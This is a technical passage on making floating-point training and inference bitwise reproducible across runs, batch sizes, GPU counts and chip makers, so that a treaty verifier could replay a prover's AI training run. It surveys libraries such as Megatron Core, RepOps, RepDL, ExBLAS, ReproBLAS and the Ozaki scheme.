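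Huawei's communication library has a setting, HCCL_DETERMINISTIC, that makes sums across its Ascend chips give the same result on every run. The setting covers the all-reduce, which computes those sums, but not the arithmetic within each chip.

### A whole training run on one kind of cluster

A training run uses many libraries, and several need their own settings to be deterministic. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page describes how to exactly repeat reinforcement learning with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large language models. The user removes one version of the attention kernels, turns on Megatron's deterministic mode, makes NCCL use a ring for its sums, forbids nondeterministic algorithms in another NVIDIA library, and fixes cuBLAS's scratch memory. A prover would have to declare all these settings along with the program.

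The most relevant overhead figure for a treaty is for the Megatron Core library. Aithal and colleagues at NVIDIA described bitwise-deterministic pretraining with it in October 2026. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead of this deterministic mode at 2 percent for training in 8-bit and 4-bit floating point, and confirms that the mode covers the backward pass. A prover can therefore make a training run repeatable on current software with very little overhead.

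Their comparison also shows that the guarantee holds only between runs with the same batch size, number of GPUs and hardware. This is probably why it adds so little overhead. The developers can keep any fast order of addition, as long as the order is the same each time.

A verifier with fewer chips of the same model could in principle replay such a run. Each chip would do the work of several in turn, and software would add the partial results in the same order as the prover's cluster. The replay would be slow, and the verifier would need to know the exact layout and the order of additions in every all-reduce, which the libraries normally set automatically.

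Changing how the work is divided can also change which examples go into a training step. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that keeps the examples in each step identical when the number of GPUs changes, provided the recipe for preparing the data stays fixed. The loader does not control how the chips round the calculations on those examples.

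### Batch invariance

A model that gives the same answers whenever a run is repeated can still answer a question differently if the chip processes other questions alongside it. Rhyner and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, 32 questions using deterministic 16-bit arithmetic on AMD chips. The model gave the same answers on every repetition when it processed the questions one at a time. When it processed them in batches of four, 3 of the 32 answers changed, and when four GPUs shared each batch, 7 changed.

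A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one input doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) made this property widely known. An inference server groups requests that arrive together, so the batch size varies. Kernels that aren't batch-invariant then split their sums differently, and the results can look random to a user who can't see the other requests.

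The remedy is to split each sum the same way for every batch size. The matrix multiplication kernel computes each sum on a single processor within the chip, even if other processors are idle. The attention kernel cuts its sums into pieces of a fixed size. With these kernels, Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs.

Yang and colleagues report about 20 percent lower matrix-multiplication throughput than cuBLAS. Published slowdowns for a complete inference server are larger and don't quite agree. Rhyner and colleagues list 1.6 to 2.1 times the ordinary latency in *CertiSum*. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives a "61.5% throughput cost", but a server that lost 61.5 percent of its throughput would take 2.6 times as long. The figure more likely means 61.5 percent more time, which matches the low end of the *CertiSum* range.

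*Detent* (2026) reports that two popular inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have batch-invariant modes. It also describes a way to keep several fast kernels without letting the batch influence which one the program picks.

Batch invariance is less useful for checking training than it sounds. In the forward pass, each row of a layer's output depends only on its own row of input:

y_i = x_i · W

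Here x_i is the i-th row of input and W the matrix of weights. A verifier can therefore process the rows in smaller groups and get the same bits. But in the backward pass, the gradient for the weights adds a contribution from every row in the batch:

G = x_1ᵀ · g_1 + x_2ᵀ · g_2 + … + x_nᵀ · g_n

where g_i is the gradient at the i-th row of output. Now the batch is the very thing the chip sums over. Dividing it differently regroups the sum, and treating each row separately doesn't help. Rhyner and colleagues list the backward pass as outside what the Thinking Machines kernels provide.

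Batch-invariant kernels help with reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and then learns from them. Usually one program generates the answers and another does the training, and their arithmetic differs slightly. Several projects use these kernels to make the two programs' results match exactly.

### Changing the number of chips

Large models often spread each layer over several GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. Some layers divide a sum in the process. If C GPUs share the multiplication of an input X by weights W, each computes one part, and an all-reduce adds the parts:

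X·W = X_1·W_1 + X_2·W_2 + … + X_C·W_C

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2025) shows why batch-invariant kernels can give different results when the number of GPUs changes. To add four numbers a, b, c and d, a single GPU working in sequence computes ((a + b) + c) + d, while two GPUs compute (a + b) + (c + d). Each setup is deterministic, but their results can differ.

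Their kernels always add numbers in the same binary tree, such as (a + b) + (c + d). One GPU computes the whole tree. With two GPUs, each computes one bracket, and the all-reduce does the last addition. With four, each GPU holds one term, and the all-reduce does all three additions in the tree's order. The number of GPUs changes only where each addition happens.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in twelve setups, combining 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs with three batch sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B with ordinary kernels produced twelve different outputs per problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87, and adding the tree reduced it to one. The tests ran on two NVIDIA GPU models, but the twelve setups all used the same GPU model, so the result doesn't show that the two produce identical bits.

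The complete method increased inference time on four GPUs by 22 to 63 percent. Batch invariance accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of this and the tree for 5 to 30. The tree-based matrix kernel ran at 63 percent of cuBLAS's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues expect to make it faster, since they wrote it mainly to show that the method works.

Bitwise agreement between generation and training can also improve reinforcement learning. When the generating program on four GPUs and the training program agreed to the last bit, a small model learned to solve 73 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 60 percent with ordinary kernels. This is only one small experiment, but it gives developers a commercial reason to want bitwise agreement, apart from verification.

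### DeepSeek-V4

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone furthest in making a frontier model's software deterministic. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes kernels that are deterministic and batch-invariant from pretraining through inference. DeepSeek wanted to make training reproducible and to get the same bits in every phase.

For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS throughout with its own library, DeepGEMM. It also stopped using split-K in most situations. Split-K divides one sum among several groups of threads and helps most with very small batches, so dropping it could have slowed the model on those batches. DeepSeek says other optimizations let its kernels match or beat standard split-K in most major scenarios.

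Attention was harder. If each sequence of text goes to a single processor, the processors work through the batch in rounds, and most of them may be idle in the last round. Splitting the remaining sequences among the idle processors would normally change the order of addition. DeepSeek wrote two kernels to avoid this. The first gives each sequence to a single processor and handles the full rounds. The second splits each sequence across several processors in the last round but adds in exactly the same order as the first, so the choice between them affects only speed.

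In the backward pass, the main obstacle to determinism was the atomic additions in the usual attention kernel. DeepSeek gives each processor its own buffer and adds the buffers in a fixed order. In the mixture-of-experts layers, several chips write into the same memory on a receiving chip and compete for positions, so DeepSeek fixes the order of the tokens beforehand and gives each sender separate space. One small matrix multiplication still needs split-K, so its kernel writes out each partial sum and a second kernel adds them in order.

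DeepSeek also had to stop the compiler from rearranging the formulas. It writes most of its kernels in a language called TileLang, whose compiler leaves fast-math off by default. Programmers must explicitly request an approximate exponential, logarithm or sine, and they can also request operations with a stated IEEE 754 rounding. The compiler's rules for simplifying formulas follow those of NVIDIA's own compiler, and programmers can fix the data's layout in memory. A TileLang kernel can then match a hand-written NVIDIA kernel bit for bit, though both are programs for NVIDIA chips.

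*DeepSeek-V4* gives no figures for the overhead, describing it as "minimal" for the kernels in general and "negligible" for batch-invariant attention when the model generates text. These descriptions are encouraging because they come from a company that trains frontier models, but a negotiator can't derive a percentage from them. Keeping the overhead low also took a lot of engineering on kernels for one model design, and a less capable developer might not be able to match that.

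In its technical report, DeepSeek does not claim that these kernels produce the same bits on chips from different makers. The report does include speed tests, on NVIDIA and Huawei Ascend chips, of a scheme that lets chips communicate while they compute. The scheme ran inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as the comparison software.

### What each mode would allow a verifier to do

A treaty could require a replay to work on one of three setups. The easiest is a copy of the prover's setup, with the same chips, software and layout. Shavit's proposal for a separate trusted cluster for each type of chip needs little more than this. Replaying on fewer chips of the same model is harder, but a verifier may need this because it will rarely own a cluster as large as the prover's. Replaying on another maker's chips is the hardest.

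| Mode | What has to stay the same | Replay it supports |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch deterministic mode | PyTorch release, platform, batch and layout | On a copy of the setup |
| oneMKL | Executable, code path, number of threads | On a copy of the setup, for work on ordinary processors |
| cuBLAS with fixed scratch memory | Library version, GPU architecture and size, matrix shapes | On a copy of the setup, for matrix multiplication |
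| CUB's gpu_to_gpu setting | NVIDIA as the maker | On other NVIDIA GPUs, for plain sums |
| Megatron Core | Chips, software, batch and layout | On a copy of the setup, for a whole training run |
| Batch-invariant kernels | GPU model, software, number of GPUs per layer | With other batch sizes, for the forward pass |
| Tree-based kernels | GPU model and software | With other batch sizes and numbers of GPUs per layer, for the forward pass |
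| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | GPU model and software | On a copy of the setup, for a whole training run, and with other batches in the forward pass |

If the verifier can get the prover's chips, Megatron Core's deterministic mode meets the easiest requirement today with 2 percent overhead. The tree-based kernels let a verifier reproduce the forward pass exactly on fewer chips, but replaying training would also require using the same method for the weight gradients and the all-reduce.

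None of these modes, alone or combined, would let a verifier replay a run on another maker's chips. Nearly all of them work by fixing the order in which software adds numbers, but Rhyner and colleagues point out that different makers' chips round differently even when the order is the same. If DeepSeek ported every kernel to an AMD chip and kept every addition in the same order, the first ordinary matrix multiplication could still give a different result.

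## Prescribing the order of every addition

The most direct way to write a canonical arithmetic is to prescribe every step of the calculation. The standard sets one order for each sum and one result for each elementary operation, such as a multiplication or an exponential. Two conforming chips that start from the same bits then get the same result from the first operation, use it as input to the same second operation, and continue to produce identical bits until the end of the run. The prescribed result need not be the most accurate one, as long as every chip returns it.

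The ordinary arithmetic units of many chips already follow IEEE 754 for 32-bit numbers, which is why Fuadi and colleagues got matching results from an NVIDIA and an AMD chip once they bypassed the matrix units. The shared standard must still specify the order of each sum and the operations that IEEE 754 leaves open.

### One sum in three orders

Take eight terms, a1 to a8, in 32-bit floating point:

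2^24, 1, 1, 1, −2^24, 1, 1, 1

The true total is 6. Three reasonable orders of addition give three different answers:

| Order | Grouping | Result | Longest chain of additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | ((((((a1 + a2) + a3) + a4) + a5) + a6) + a7) + a8 | 3 | 7 |
| Balanced tree, neighbors first | ((a1 + a2) + (a3 + a4)) + ((a5 + a6) + (a7 + a8)) | 5 | 3 |
| Balanced tree, distant terms first | ((a1 + a5) + (a3 + a7)) + ((a2 + a6) + (a4 + a8)) | 6 | 3 |

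In the sequential order, the first three ones are lost to rounding when added to 2^24, so only the last three count toward the sum. The neighbors-first tree loses only a2, because it adds a3 and a4 to get 2 before adding them to the large number. The last tree loses nothing, because the inputs happen to be in an order that lets it cancel the two large numbers immediately. If −2^24 moves to second place, the sequential order gives 6 and the last tree gives 5.

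A standard that asked only for "a balanced tree" would be ambiguous, because such a tree can pair either neighboring or distant values first. Yang and colleagues report that Triton, a widely used language for GPU kernels, pairs distant values first when the threads in a bundle combine their totals. They added a mode that pairs neighbors first. The standard would also need a rule for leftover terms when the number of terms isn't a power of two.

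All three orders take seven additions, but they differ in how many can happen at once. In the sequential order, each addition needs the result of the one before it. In a tree, the chip can do the four additions at the bottom together, then two, then one. For n terms, the longest chain of dependent additions is n − 1 in the sequential order and log2(n), rounded up, in a balanced tree. For a sum of 16,384 products, the chain is 16,383 additions long in the sequential order and 14 in the tree.

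The sequential order can still be fast, because a matrix multiplication contains many separate sums and the chip can work on them in parallel. Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025) suggest in *RepDL* that a sequential order is efficient if there are more independent sums than arithmetic units. Some layers of ResNet-50, an older image-recognition network, compute 802,816 sums for a single image, while an NVIDIA A100 has 6,912 ordinary arithmetic units. A tree is more useful when there are few sums and each is long.

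Enforcing a tree can also have little effect on speed. Yang and colleagues built the neighbors-first tree into Triton's compiler and tested it on 27 kernels on two NVIDIA GPU models. Nineteen ran within 10 percent of their speed without a fixed order, and five of the ten on the H100 ran faster with the fixed order. The compiler can use different instructions to produce the same tree on AMD chips. These results are for sums outside the matrix unit.

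For matrix multiplication, Yang and colleagues worked out which details a written description has to include:

- where the kernel cuts each sum into parts, and whether a part takes neighboring terms or terms at regular intervals
- the number format of the partial totals, and of the total that combines them
- how many products one matrix instruction adds, and whether adding its result to the running total takes a separate rounding
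- whether a short piece left over at the end of a sum comes first or last

A standard can let each operator choose the sizes of the tiles into which a kernel divides the matrices. Each entry of the result has its own running total, so assigning entries to different groups of threads doesn't affect any sum. Operators need this freedom to make the kernels fast on a particular chip.

### RepOps

RepOps, from the company Gensyn, is the most complete library of this kind. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for customers who pay strangers to train a model and want a way to settle disputes when two of those strangers return different results. The dispute procedure works only if honest parties with different hardware always get the same result, down to the last bit.

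RepOps multiplies matrices with three nested loops. The outer two go through the rows and columns of the result, and the chip may compute the entries in any order or all at once. The innermost loop computes a single entry by starting from zero and adding a_i1·b_1j, then a_i2·b_2j, and so on to the last product, always in that order. RepOps also replaces the usual routines for exponentials, sines, cosines and hyperbolic tangents with its own, which perform the same basic operations in the same order on every chip.

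Arun and colleagues measured how much slower this is than PyTorch with NVIDIA's optimized library. They ran three language models entirely in 32-bit floating point: DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, and versions of Llama 3.1 with 1 billion and 8 billion. The table shows the extra time.

| GPU | Model | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | DistilBERT | 74% | 258% |
| T4 | Llama, 1 billion | 218% | 374% |
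| A100, 40 GB | DistilBERT | 84% | 312% |
| A100, 40 GB | Llama, 1 billion | 58% | 67% |
| A100, 80 GB | Llama, 8 billion | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Small matrices slow down the most because they have too few independent sums to keep the chip busy. Multiplying 256-by-256 matrices took about 200 percent longer than with the ordinary library. For large matrices, the safest figures to use are the article's benchmark results, which show a slowdown of about 35 percent on the T4 and 60 to 70 percent on another GPU, the RTX 3090. Elsewhere the article gives different figures, with less than 30 percent in its introduction and 30 to 60 percent in a later passage.

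Even the 67 percent for training the smaller Llama on an A100 is a poor guide to the overhead under a treaty. Both programs in the comparison used 32-bit arithmetic, but developers usually train large models in 16-bit or shorter formats, where matrix units provide most of the speed, and the figures don't include the loss of that speed. The benchmarks also used only NVIDIA GPUs, one at a time, although Gensyn separately published a demonstration in which some Llama models give the same results on a CPU and a GPU. Gensyn later extended RepOps to a 48-GPU training run of a model called Open-1B.

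RepOps currently allows some variation between chips. Gensyn's documentation page *Internals* explains that the kernels adapt the tiles of the result to each GPU's memory but never change how they divide the sums. Recent releases made more operators match between CPUs and Apple chips, so the library was probably still incomplete there.

RepOps is also proprietary. States could hardly rely on one company's closed code to decide whether a rival had cheated, so they would need to write down RepOps's rules in full or commission an open library.

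### Conventions for single operations

A fixed order of additions does not guarantee the same bits if one chip rounds once where another rounds twice. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists the conventions that RepOps needed to give the same bits on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs.

Implementations differ on whether to ban fused multiply-add. Donaghy and colleagues turned it off for ordinary processors and used explicit instructions on GPUs to multiply first and then add. RepDL turns it on because it is faster and more accurate. Gensyn's documentation for a recent version of RepOps also describes sums that use fused multiply-add, which contradicts the Open-1B article.

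Either convention works if everyone follows it, but a standard that chose fusion would have to specify where it applies. In a·b + c·d, for instance, a chip can fuse the addition with either product. It then rounds the other product before adding, so the two choices can give different results. A compiler setting that permits fusion without specifying where would leave this choice open.

The standard also needs a rule for averages, because training divides gradients by the number of examples or machines that contributed to them. A CPU performs a correctly rounded division, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a precomputed reciprocal instead. In 32-bit arithmetic, 5/6 gives 0.83333331, but 5 times the rounded value of 1/6 gives 0.83333337. Donaghy and colleagues prescribe the multiplication everywhere.

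Subnormal numbers, which are very small, posed a harder problem because Apple's GPUs always replace them with zero, both as inputs and as results. CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs normally keep them but can be set to replace them with zero, so RepOps does this on every machine. Donaghy and colleagues generalize this to any set of machines: "adopt the behavior of the least capable one deliberately".

The right convention depends on which machines have to take part. Gensyn includes Apple's GPUs because it wants volunteers to check Open-1B on their own computers. An agreement that covered only data-center chips might be able to keep subnormal numbers. But if a state joined later with a chip that could not follow the existing rules, the parties would have to change them, and runs recorded under the old rules would not replay under the new ones.

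The rule also assumes that the more capable machines can imitate the least capable one. For subnormal numbers, this takes only a setting or an extra instruction. Matrix units, however, may have no minimum behavior that all of them can reproduce.

### RepDL and correct rounding

RepDL, an open-source library from Microsoft, instead requires correct rounding for functions such as the exponential. This means the library must return the representable number that the rounding rule selects for the exact mathematical result. A standard can state this requirement in one sentence without prescribing an algorithm, so each maker can write its own routine. A standard that prescribed the sequence of operations would have to list every operation and constant.

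Correct rounding takes more work because the exponential of nearly every floating-point number has infinitely many digits, so a program can only approximate it. The program computes some extra digits and checks whether they are enough to tell which side of the midpoint between two representable numbers the exact value is on. If not, it computes more. RepDL uses existing libraries for correctly rounded functions or computes in higher precision.

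A 32-bit format has only about 4.3 billion bit patterns, so it is practical for an inspector to test a function of one variable on every input. For *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya recorded the output of an NVIDIA chip's built-in exponential function for every 32-bit input.

RepDL fixes the order in which the terms of a sum are added. The default order is sequential, and a balanced order is available under a separate name. Xie, Zhang and Chen considered methods that give the same result in any order but judged them too inefficient for deep learning. Newer work on exact sums has weakened that argument.

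RepDL also fixes the form of each formula. Batch normalization, a common step in image networks, rescales a value x using a mean μ, a spread s, and two adjustable numbers w and b. On paper, these two versions are equal:

((x − μ) / s) · w + b

(w / s) · (x − μ) + b

If x − μ is 5, s is 6, w is 1 and b is 0, the first version computes 5 / 6 and the second computes 1/6 times 5, which give different results, as in the example above. PyTorch's documentation gives one formula, but the underlying libraries may use another. RepDL gives each version its own name so that a program always specifies which one to use. A treaty standard would need to do the same for every layer, loss function and optimizer.

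The evidence for RepDL is thin. The example of reproducible training on Microsoft's code page, *RepDL*, is a small network that learns to read handwritten digits. It reaches 98.04 percent accuracy. Different devices, which Microsoft does not name, produce the same hash of the network before training and the same hash after it. The library covers only part of PyTorch, and Microsoft describes it as a research project not meant for production.

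Xie, Zhang and Chen write that RepDL can "degrade performance mildly", but give no measurements. Rhyner and colleagues list its overhead as not reported and its reproducibility as partial or only argued for. RepDL works only in 32-bit floating point. Its developers want to add shorter formats, but say this is harder because the arithmetic of matrix units is not standardized.

### The order inside the matrix unit

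Software can't prescribe the order of additions inside a matrix instruction, where the order is, in Cankaya's words, "fixed in silicon". The A100's matrix unit, for example, adds eight products and the running total in one step, so it can't follow the sequential order that RepOps uses or either of the trees in the table above.

This design avoids the normalizing and rounding that IEEE 754 arithmetic would require after every multiply-add. Khattak and Mikaitis explain that the circuits for these steps are relatively expensive and may not be worth including, since AI tends to tolerate rounding errors.

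Chipmakers also avoid committing to any particular behavior. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's programming manual as stating that the "accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified". Two chips can also return different bits while both complying with the Open Compute Project's industry specification for microscaling formats, which are very short number formats. Rhyner and colleagues point out that the specification fixes how bits represent numbers but not the order, precision or rounding of sums.

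Drafters could write one maker's matrix arithmetic into the standard, but other makers' matrix units could not follow it. For example, suppose a running total is 2 − 2^−22 and the only nonzero products to add are 2^−22 and 2^−23 + 2^−30. The exact total is just above the midpoint between two neighboring 32-bit numbers, 2 and 2 + 2^−22, so correct rounding gives 2 + 2^−22. AMD's MI300X returns that value, but NVIDIA's H100 drops the extra digits and returns 2.

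When the 2^−30 is changed to 2^−31, the correct answer is still the larger number, but the MI300X now returns 2 as well. Khattak and colleagues traced this to an extra step in which the chip rounds the sum down to 32 bits before its final rounding. They discovered the step only because their model of the chip failed on random inputs.

If the standard prescribed NVIDIA's arithmetic, a party with AMD or Huawei chips would have to emulate it in software for every matrix multiplication, while a rival with NVIDIA chips trained at full speed. NVIDIA would also have to keep that arithmetic in its new chips, although it has changed the window or the block size in several generations.

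A prescribed order can still use the matrix units if all parties' units round the same way. For 16-bit inputs, the H100 and B200 have the same window, block size and final rounding, so an agreement limited to these chips could treat each block of sixteen products as a single operation and prescribe the order of the blocks. This would be harder for 8-bit floating point, because the H100's native instruction keeps far fewer digits. No published measurements show floating-point matrix units from different makers that match.

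Otherwise, floating-point calculations have to bypass the matrix units. RepOps does this to get the same result from a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, but it is slow. Donaghy and colleagues report that on a machine with eight H100s, its bfloat16 kernels trained a model at about one-twelfth of the speed of ordinary PyTorch. Better kernels might recover some of the lost speed, but they would not match the matrix units. To use those units, Donaghy and colleagues ran most of Open-1B's matrix multiplications in 8-bit integers.

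## Making sums exact so that their order does not matter

A standard doesn't need to specify the order of addition if no addition rounds. Adding the eight terms 2^24, 1, 1, 1, −2^24, 1, 1, 1 in three different orders gave 3, 5 and 6 with rounding, but a chip that keeps every digit gets 6 in all three. If the exact total doesn't fit the output format, the chip rounds it once, at the end. The standard can then require the correctly rounded sum and let each chipmaker choose how to compute it, as RepDL does for exponentials.

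The idea comes from scientific computing, where the results of simulations spread over thousands of processors can also change with the order of their sums. Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen (2020), in *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation*, mention a use close to verification, where a contract may require several parties to agree on the result of a simulation, such as one of whether a proposed building would survive an earthquake.

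### A register long enough for any sum

Floating-point numbers have a limited range, so a long enough register can hold any sum of them exactly. The largest 64-bit number is just under 2^1024, and the smallest positive one is 2^−1074. A register needs 1,024 binary places before the point and 1,074 after it to hold every digit of every 64-bit number, which is 2,098 bits, plus a few for the sign and carries.

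Matrix multiplication adds products, which have twice as many digits and twice the range of exponents as the numbers being multiplied, so an exact sum for 64-bit numbers needs 4,196 bits. The mathematician Ulrich Kulisch proposed a register of 4,288 bits, which leaves 92 bits for carries. That is more than enough, because adding n products of the largest size takes only about log2(n) extra bits. By the same count, 32-bit numbers need 277 bits for a plain sum and 554 for a sum of products.

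No common chip has such a register, so software has to imitate one. *Numerical Reproducibility for the Parallel Reduction on Multi- and Many-Core Architectures* (Collange, Defour and colleagues, 2015) laid the basis for ExBLAS, a library that does this with an array of 64-bit integers. Each integer holds 56 bits of the sum and has 8 spare bits for carries. To add a number, the program lines up its digits with the array and adds them to the one or two integers they overlap. The spare bits let the program pass carries along the array at most once every 128 additions.

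Looking up the right place in the array for every number is slow. ExBLAS therefore tries a faster method first, which recovers the rounding error of each ordinary addition:

r = a + b

z = r − a

s = (a − (r − z)) + (b − z)

The chip rounds each of these operations in the usual way, but r + s equals a + b exactly as long as nothing overflows. With a = 2^24 and b = 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, r is 2^24 and z is 0, so s is 1, the amount that rounding removed from r. ExBLAS keeps several running totals, adds each new number to the largest, and passes the rounding error down to the next. It uses the long array only for errors that remain after the smallest total, and at the end to combine everything and round once.

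How much this slows a computation depends on what the chip would otherwise be doing:

| Calculation | Slowdown compared with ordinary arithmetic |
|---|---|
| ExBLAS, sums of 16 million numbers per processor on 64 processors | 7.8 to 9.2% |
| ExBLAS, sums small enough for the processor's cache | 2 to 5 times |
| ExBLAS, sums of numbers with extremely different sizes | 3 to 44 times |
| ExBLAS, matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA GPU | up to 12 times |
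| ExBLAS, matrix multiplication on an AMD GPU | up to 16 times |

In a long sum, the processor spends most of its time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory. Collange and colleagues calculate that their desktop processor could carry out 68 operations on each number without slowing down, so the extra additions needed for an exact sum take almost no extra time. The overhead can also be modest for a whole program that isn't limited by its arithmetic. *Reproducibility strategies for parallel preconditioned Conjugate Gradient* reports a 29 percent overhead for an equation solver that uses the ExBLAS approach on 768 processes.

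Matrix multiplication has no such spare capacity, because it uses each number many times once it has arrived, which already keeps the arithmetic units busy. The figures for matrices come from *Reproducible and Accurate Matrix Multiplication* (Iakymchuk, Defour and colleagues, 2016), which tested 64-bit arithmetic on GPUs that are now old. The paper also found that the result matrix could take up 76 times as much memory during the calculation, because each entry needs its own long accumulator. AI training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so a standard could not simply require ExBLAS.

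### ReproBLAS: the same approximation in every order

ReproBLAS, from the University of California, Berkeley, saves memory by keeping only the leading part of a sum. It divides the range of exponents into fixed bins and cuts each number into slices, one for each bin. It then adds the slices in each bin separately, without rounding.

For 32-bit numbers, each bin is 13 binary places wide. Three neighboring bins hold multiples of 4,096, multiples of 0.5 and multiples of 2^−14. To slice a number, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of 4,096, rounds what remains to the nearest multiple of 0.5, and rounds what still remains to the nearest multiple of 2^−14. Here are the slices for a sum of four terms:

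| Term | Multiple of 4,096 | Multiple of 0.5 | Multiple of 2^−14 | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,192 | 1,808 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.125 | 0 | 3 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2^−16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2^−16 |
| −9,999 | −8,192 | −1,807 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 4 | 0.125 | |

The program adds the three columns and combines their totals to get 4.125. The exact total is 4.125 + 2^−16, which a 32-bit number can hold. ReproBLAS is therefore reproducible but not exact. Ahrens and colleagues write that it computes "a well-defined approximation of the sum exactly".

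The program chooses which bins to keep based on the largest term, which is the same in any order. If 2^−16 comes first, the program stores it in a lower bin, then drops that bin when it reaches 10,000. Ordinary 32-bit addition, by contrast, gives 4.125 if it adds the terms as listed, but 4.125 + 2^−16 if it adds 10,000 and −9,999 first.

For 64-bit numbers, the bins are 40 places wide, and by default the program keeps three of them in six 64-bit words. The error for n terms x_1 to x_n stays below

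n · 2^−80 · max|x_i| + 7 · 2^−53 · |x_1 + … + x_n|

This limit is usually tighter than the one for ordinary addition. But adding n numbers this way takes about 9n floating-point operations and 3n bitwise operations, compared with about n additions for the ordinary method. In the test by Collange and colleagues on 64 processors, ReproBLAS was 20.6 percent slower than ordinary summation. Demmel, Nguyen and Ahrens (2015), in *Cost of Floating-Point Reproducibility*, put the slowdown at about eight times for calculations within one processor and warn that it is worse for matrix multiplication.

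A standard based on ReproBLAS would be longer than one based on exact sums. It would have to specify the width and position of the bins, the number of bins to keep, the rule for slicing, and how to turn the column totals back into one number, because changing any of these can change the answer.

Demmel and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which the program cuts the input into fixed blocks, adds up each block with fast ordinary operations, and uses the reproducible method only to combine the block totals. In training, this could make the all-reduce independent of the order in which gradients arrive from the chips. It would not help with chips of different makes, because their matrix units could compute different totals for the same block.

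### The Ozaki scheme

The Ozaki scheme can compute exact matrix products on fast matrix units. It splits each matrix into several matrices whose entries have few enough bits that the unit can multiply them and add up the products without rounding.

The principle also works in decimal. Suppose a machine has to compute 53 × 47 + 28 × 91, but its accumulator holds only two digits. It can split each number into tens and ones and compute four small sums:

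- tens with tens: 5 × 4 + 2 × 9 = 38
- tens with ones: 5 × 7 + 2 × 1 = 37
- ones with tens: 3 × 4 + 8 × 9 = 84
- ones with ones: 3 × 7 + 8 × 1 = 29

Each fits in two digits, so no digits are lost. Restoring the place values gives 3,800 + 370 + 840 + 29 = 5,039, the correct answer.

Ootomo, Ozaki and Yokota (2023), in *DGEMM on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit*, give the width of the slices. For sums of k products in a 32-bit floating-point accumulator, which has 24 significant bits, each slice can have

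α = (24 − log2 k) / 2

bits, rounded down. For k = 4,096 this gives 6 bits. A product of two 6-bit numbers has up to 12 bits, and adding 4,096 of them takes 12 more, which exactly fills the accumulator.

The slice products are the same whatever the order of addition, so the program can compute them with the chipmaker's own library, even a closed one whose order of addition is not public. *Reproducibility of Parallel Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient in Hybrid Programming Environments* (2020) describes a library, OzBLAS, that gets reproducible results this way.

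The main drawback is the number of multiplications. With s slices per matrix, the scheme needs s(s + 1)/2 matrix products, after leaving out those too small to matter. Earlier work that imitated 64-bit arithmetic on 16-bit units used 10 to 20 slices, which meant 55 to 210 products instead of one. A newer version, Ozaki scheme II, uses remainders instead of slices. It computes one exact integer product for each of several divisors and reconstructs the answer from the remainders. According to *Ozaki 2.5* (2026), the work grows in proportion to the number of divisors.

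Adding up the slice products at the end can still introduce rounding, so a standard would have to fix the order of that step or make it exact too. It would also have to fix the slices, because the usual method positions them according to the largest number in each row, and if several chips share a row, the largest number in each chip's part may differ. Rhyner and colleagues raise a related objection to a recent method that chooses the number of slices from the inputs of each call, because dividing a sum differently can then change the bits of the result.

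Scientists use the Ozaki scheme to get high precision from low-precision units. AI training doesn't need that precision and already uses short numbers. If the numbers are short enough, each one fits in a single slice, and one ordinary matrix product may be exact. Ahrens and colleagues made a similar observation about 16-bit floating point, which they left out of ReproBLAS because 16-bit numbers are easy to sum exactly in a 64-bit format.

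### Four-bit numbers in blocks

CertiSum, the system by Rhyner and colleagues, applies this to MXFP4, one of the microscaling formats whose specification lets each chipmaker decide how to add products. Each number has four bits, which can represent 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Each block of 32 numbers also shares an eight-bit power-of-two scale, so the average is 4.25 bits per number.

To convert a block, the program picks a scale to suit the block's largest number, divides every number by the scale, and rounds each result to the nearest permitted value. With a scale of 1/4, for instance, 1.3, 0.2 and −0.05 become 1.5, 0.25 and 0. The rounding is coarse, but Rhyner and colleagues cite work in which models trained with MXFP4, using the right training recipe, came close to the quality of models trained in 16-bit. The matrix units of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI350X both support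 the format.

Training in MXFP4 is also more sensitive to how the model is spread across GPUs. When Rhyner and colleagues spread an 8-billion-parameter model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predictions changed in MXFP4 as in bfloat16.

#### When the matrix unit cannot round

Doubling the permitted values gives the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, with either sign. We assume for now that all the blocks in each row have the same scale. When we multiply the entries in a row of one matrix by those in a row of the other, every product is a whole number of some common unit, and the largest possible is 12 × 12 = 144 units.

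A 32-bit accumulator holds every whole number up to 2^24. If the absolute values of all the products add up to less than that, no running total can ever reach 2^24, whatever the order and grouping. No addition has to round, so any two matrix units that return exact results when these fit will agree. The condition is

T = |a_1·b_1| + |a_2·b_2| + … + |a_n·b_n| < 2^24

where a_i and b_i are the whole numbers in the two rows. It has to use absolute values. A sum of large positive and negative products can end near zero after an earlier running total has already overflowed the 24 bits and lost a digit.

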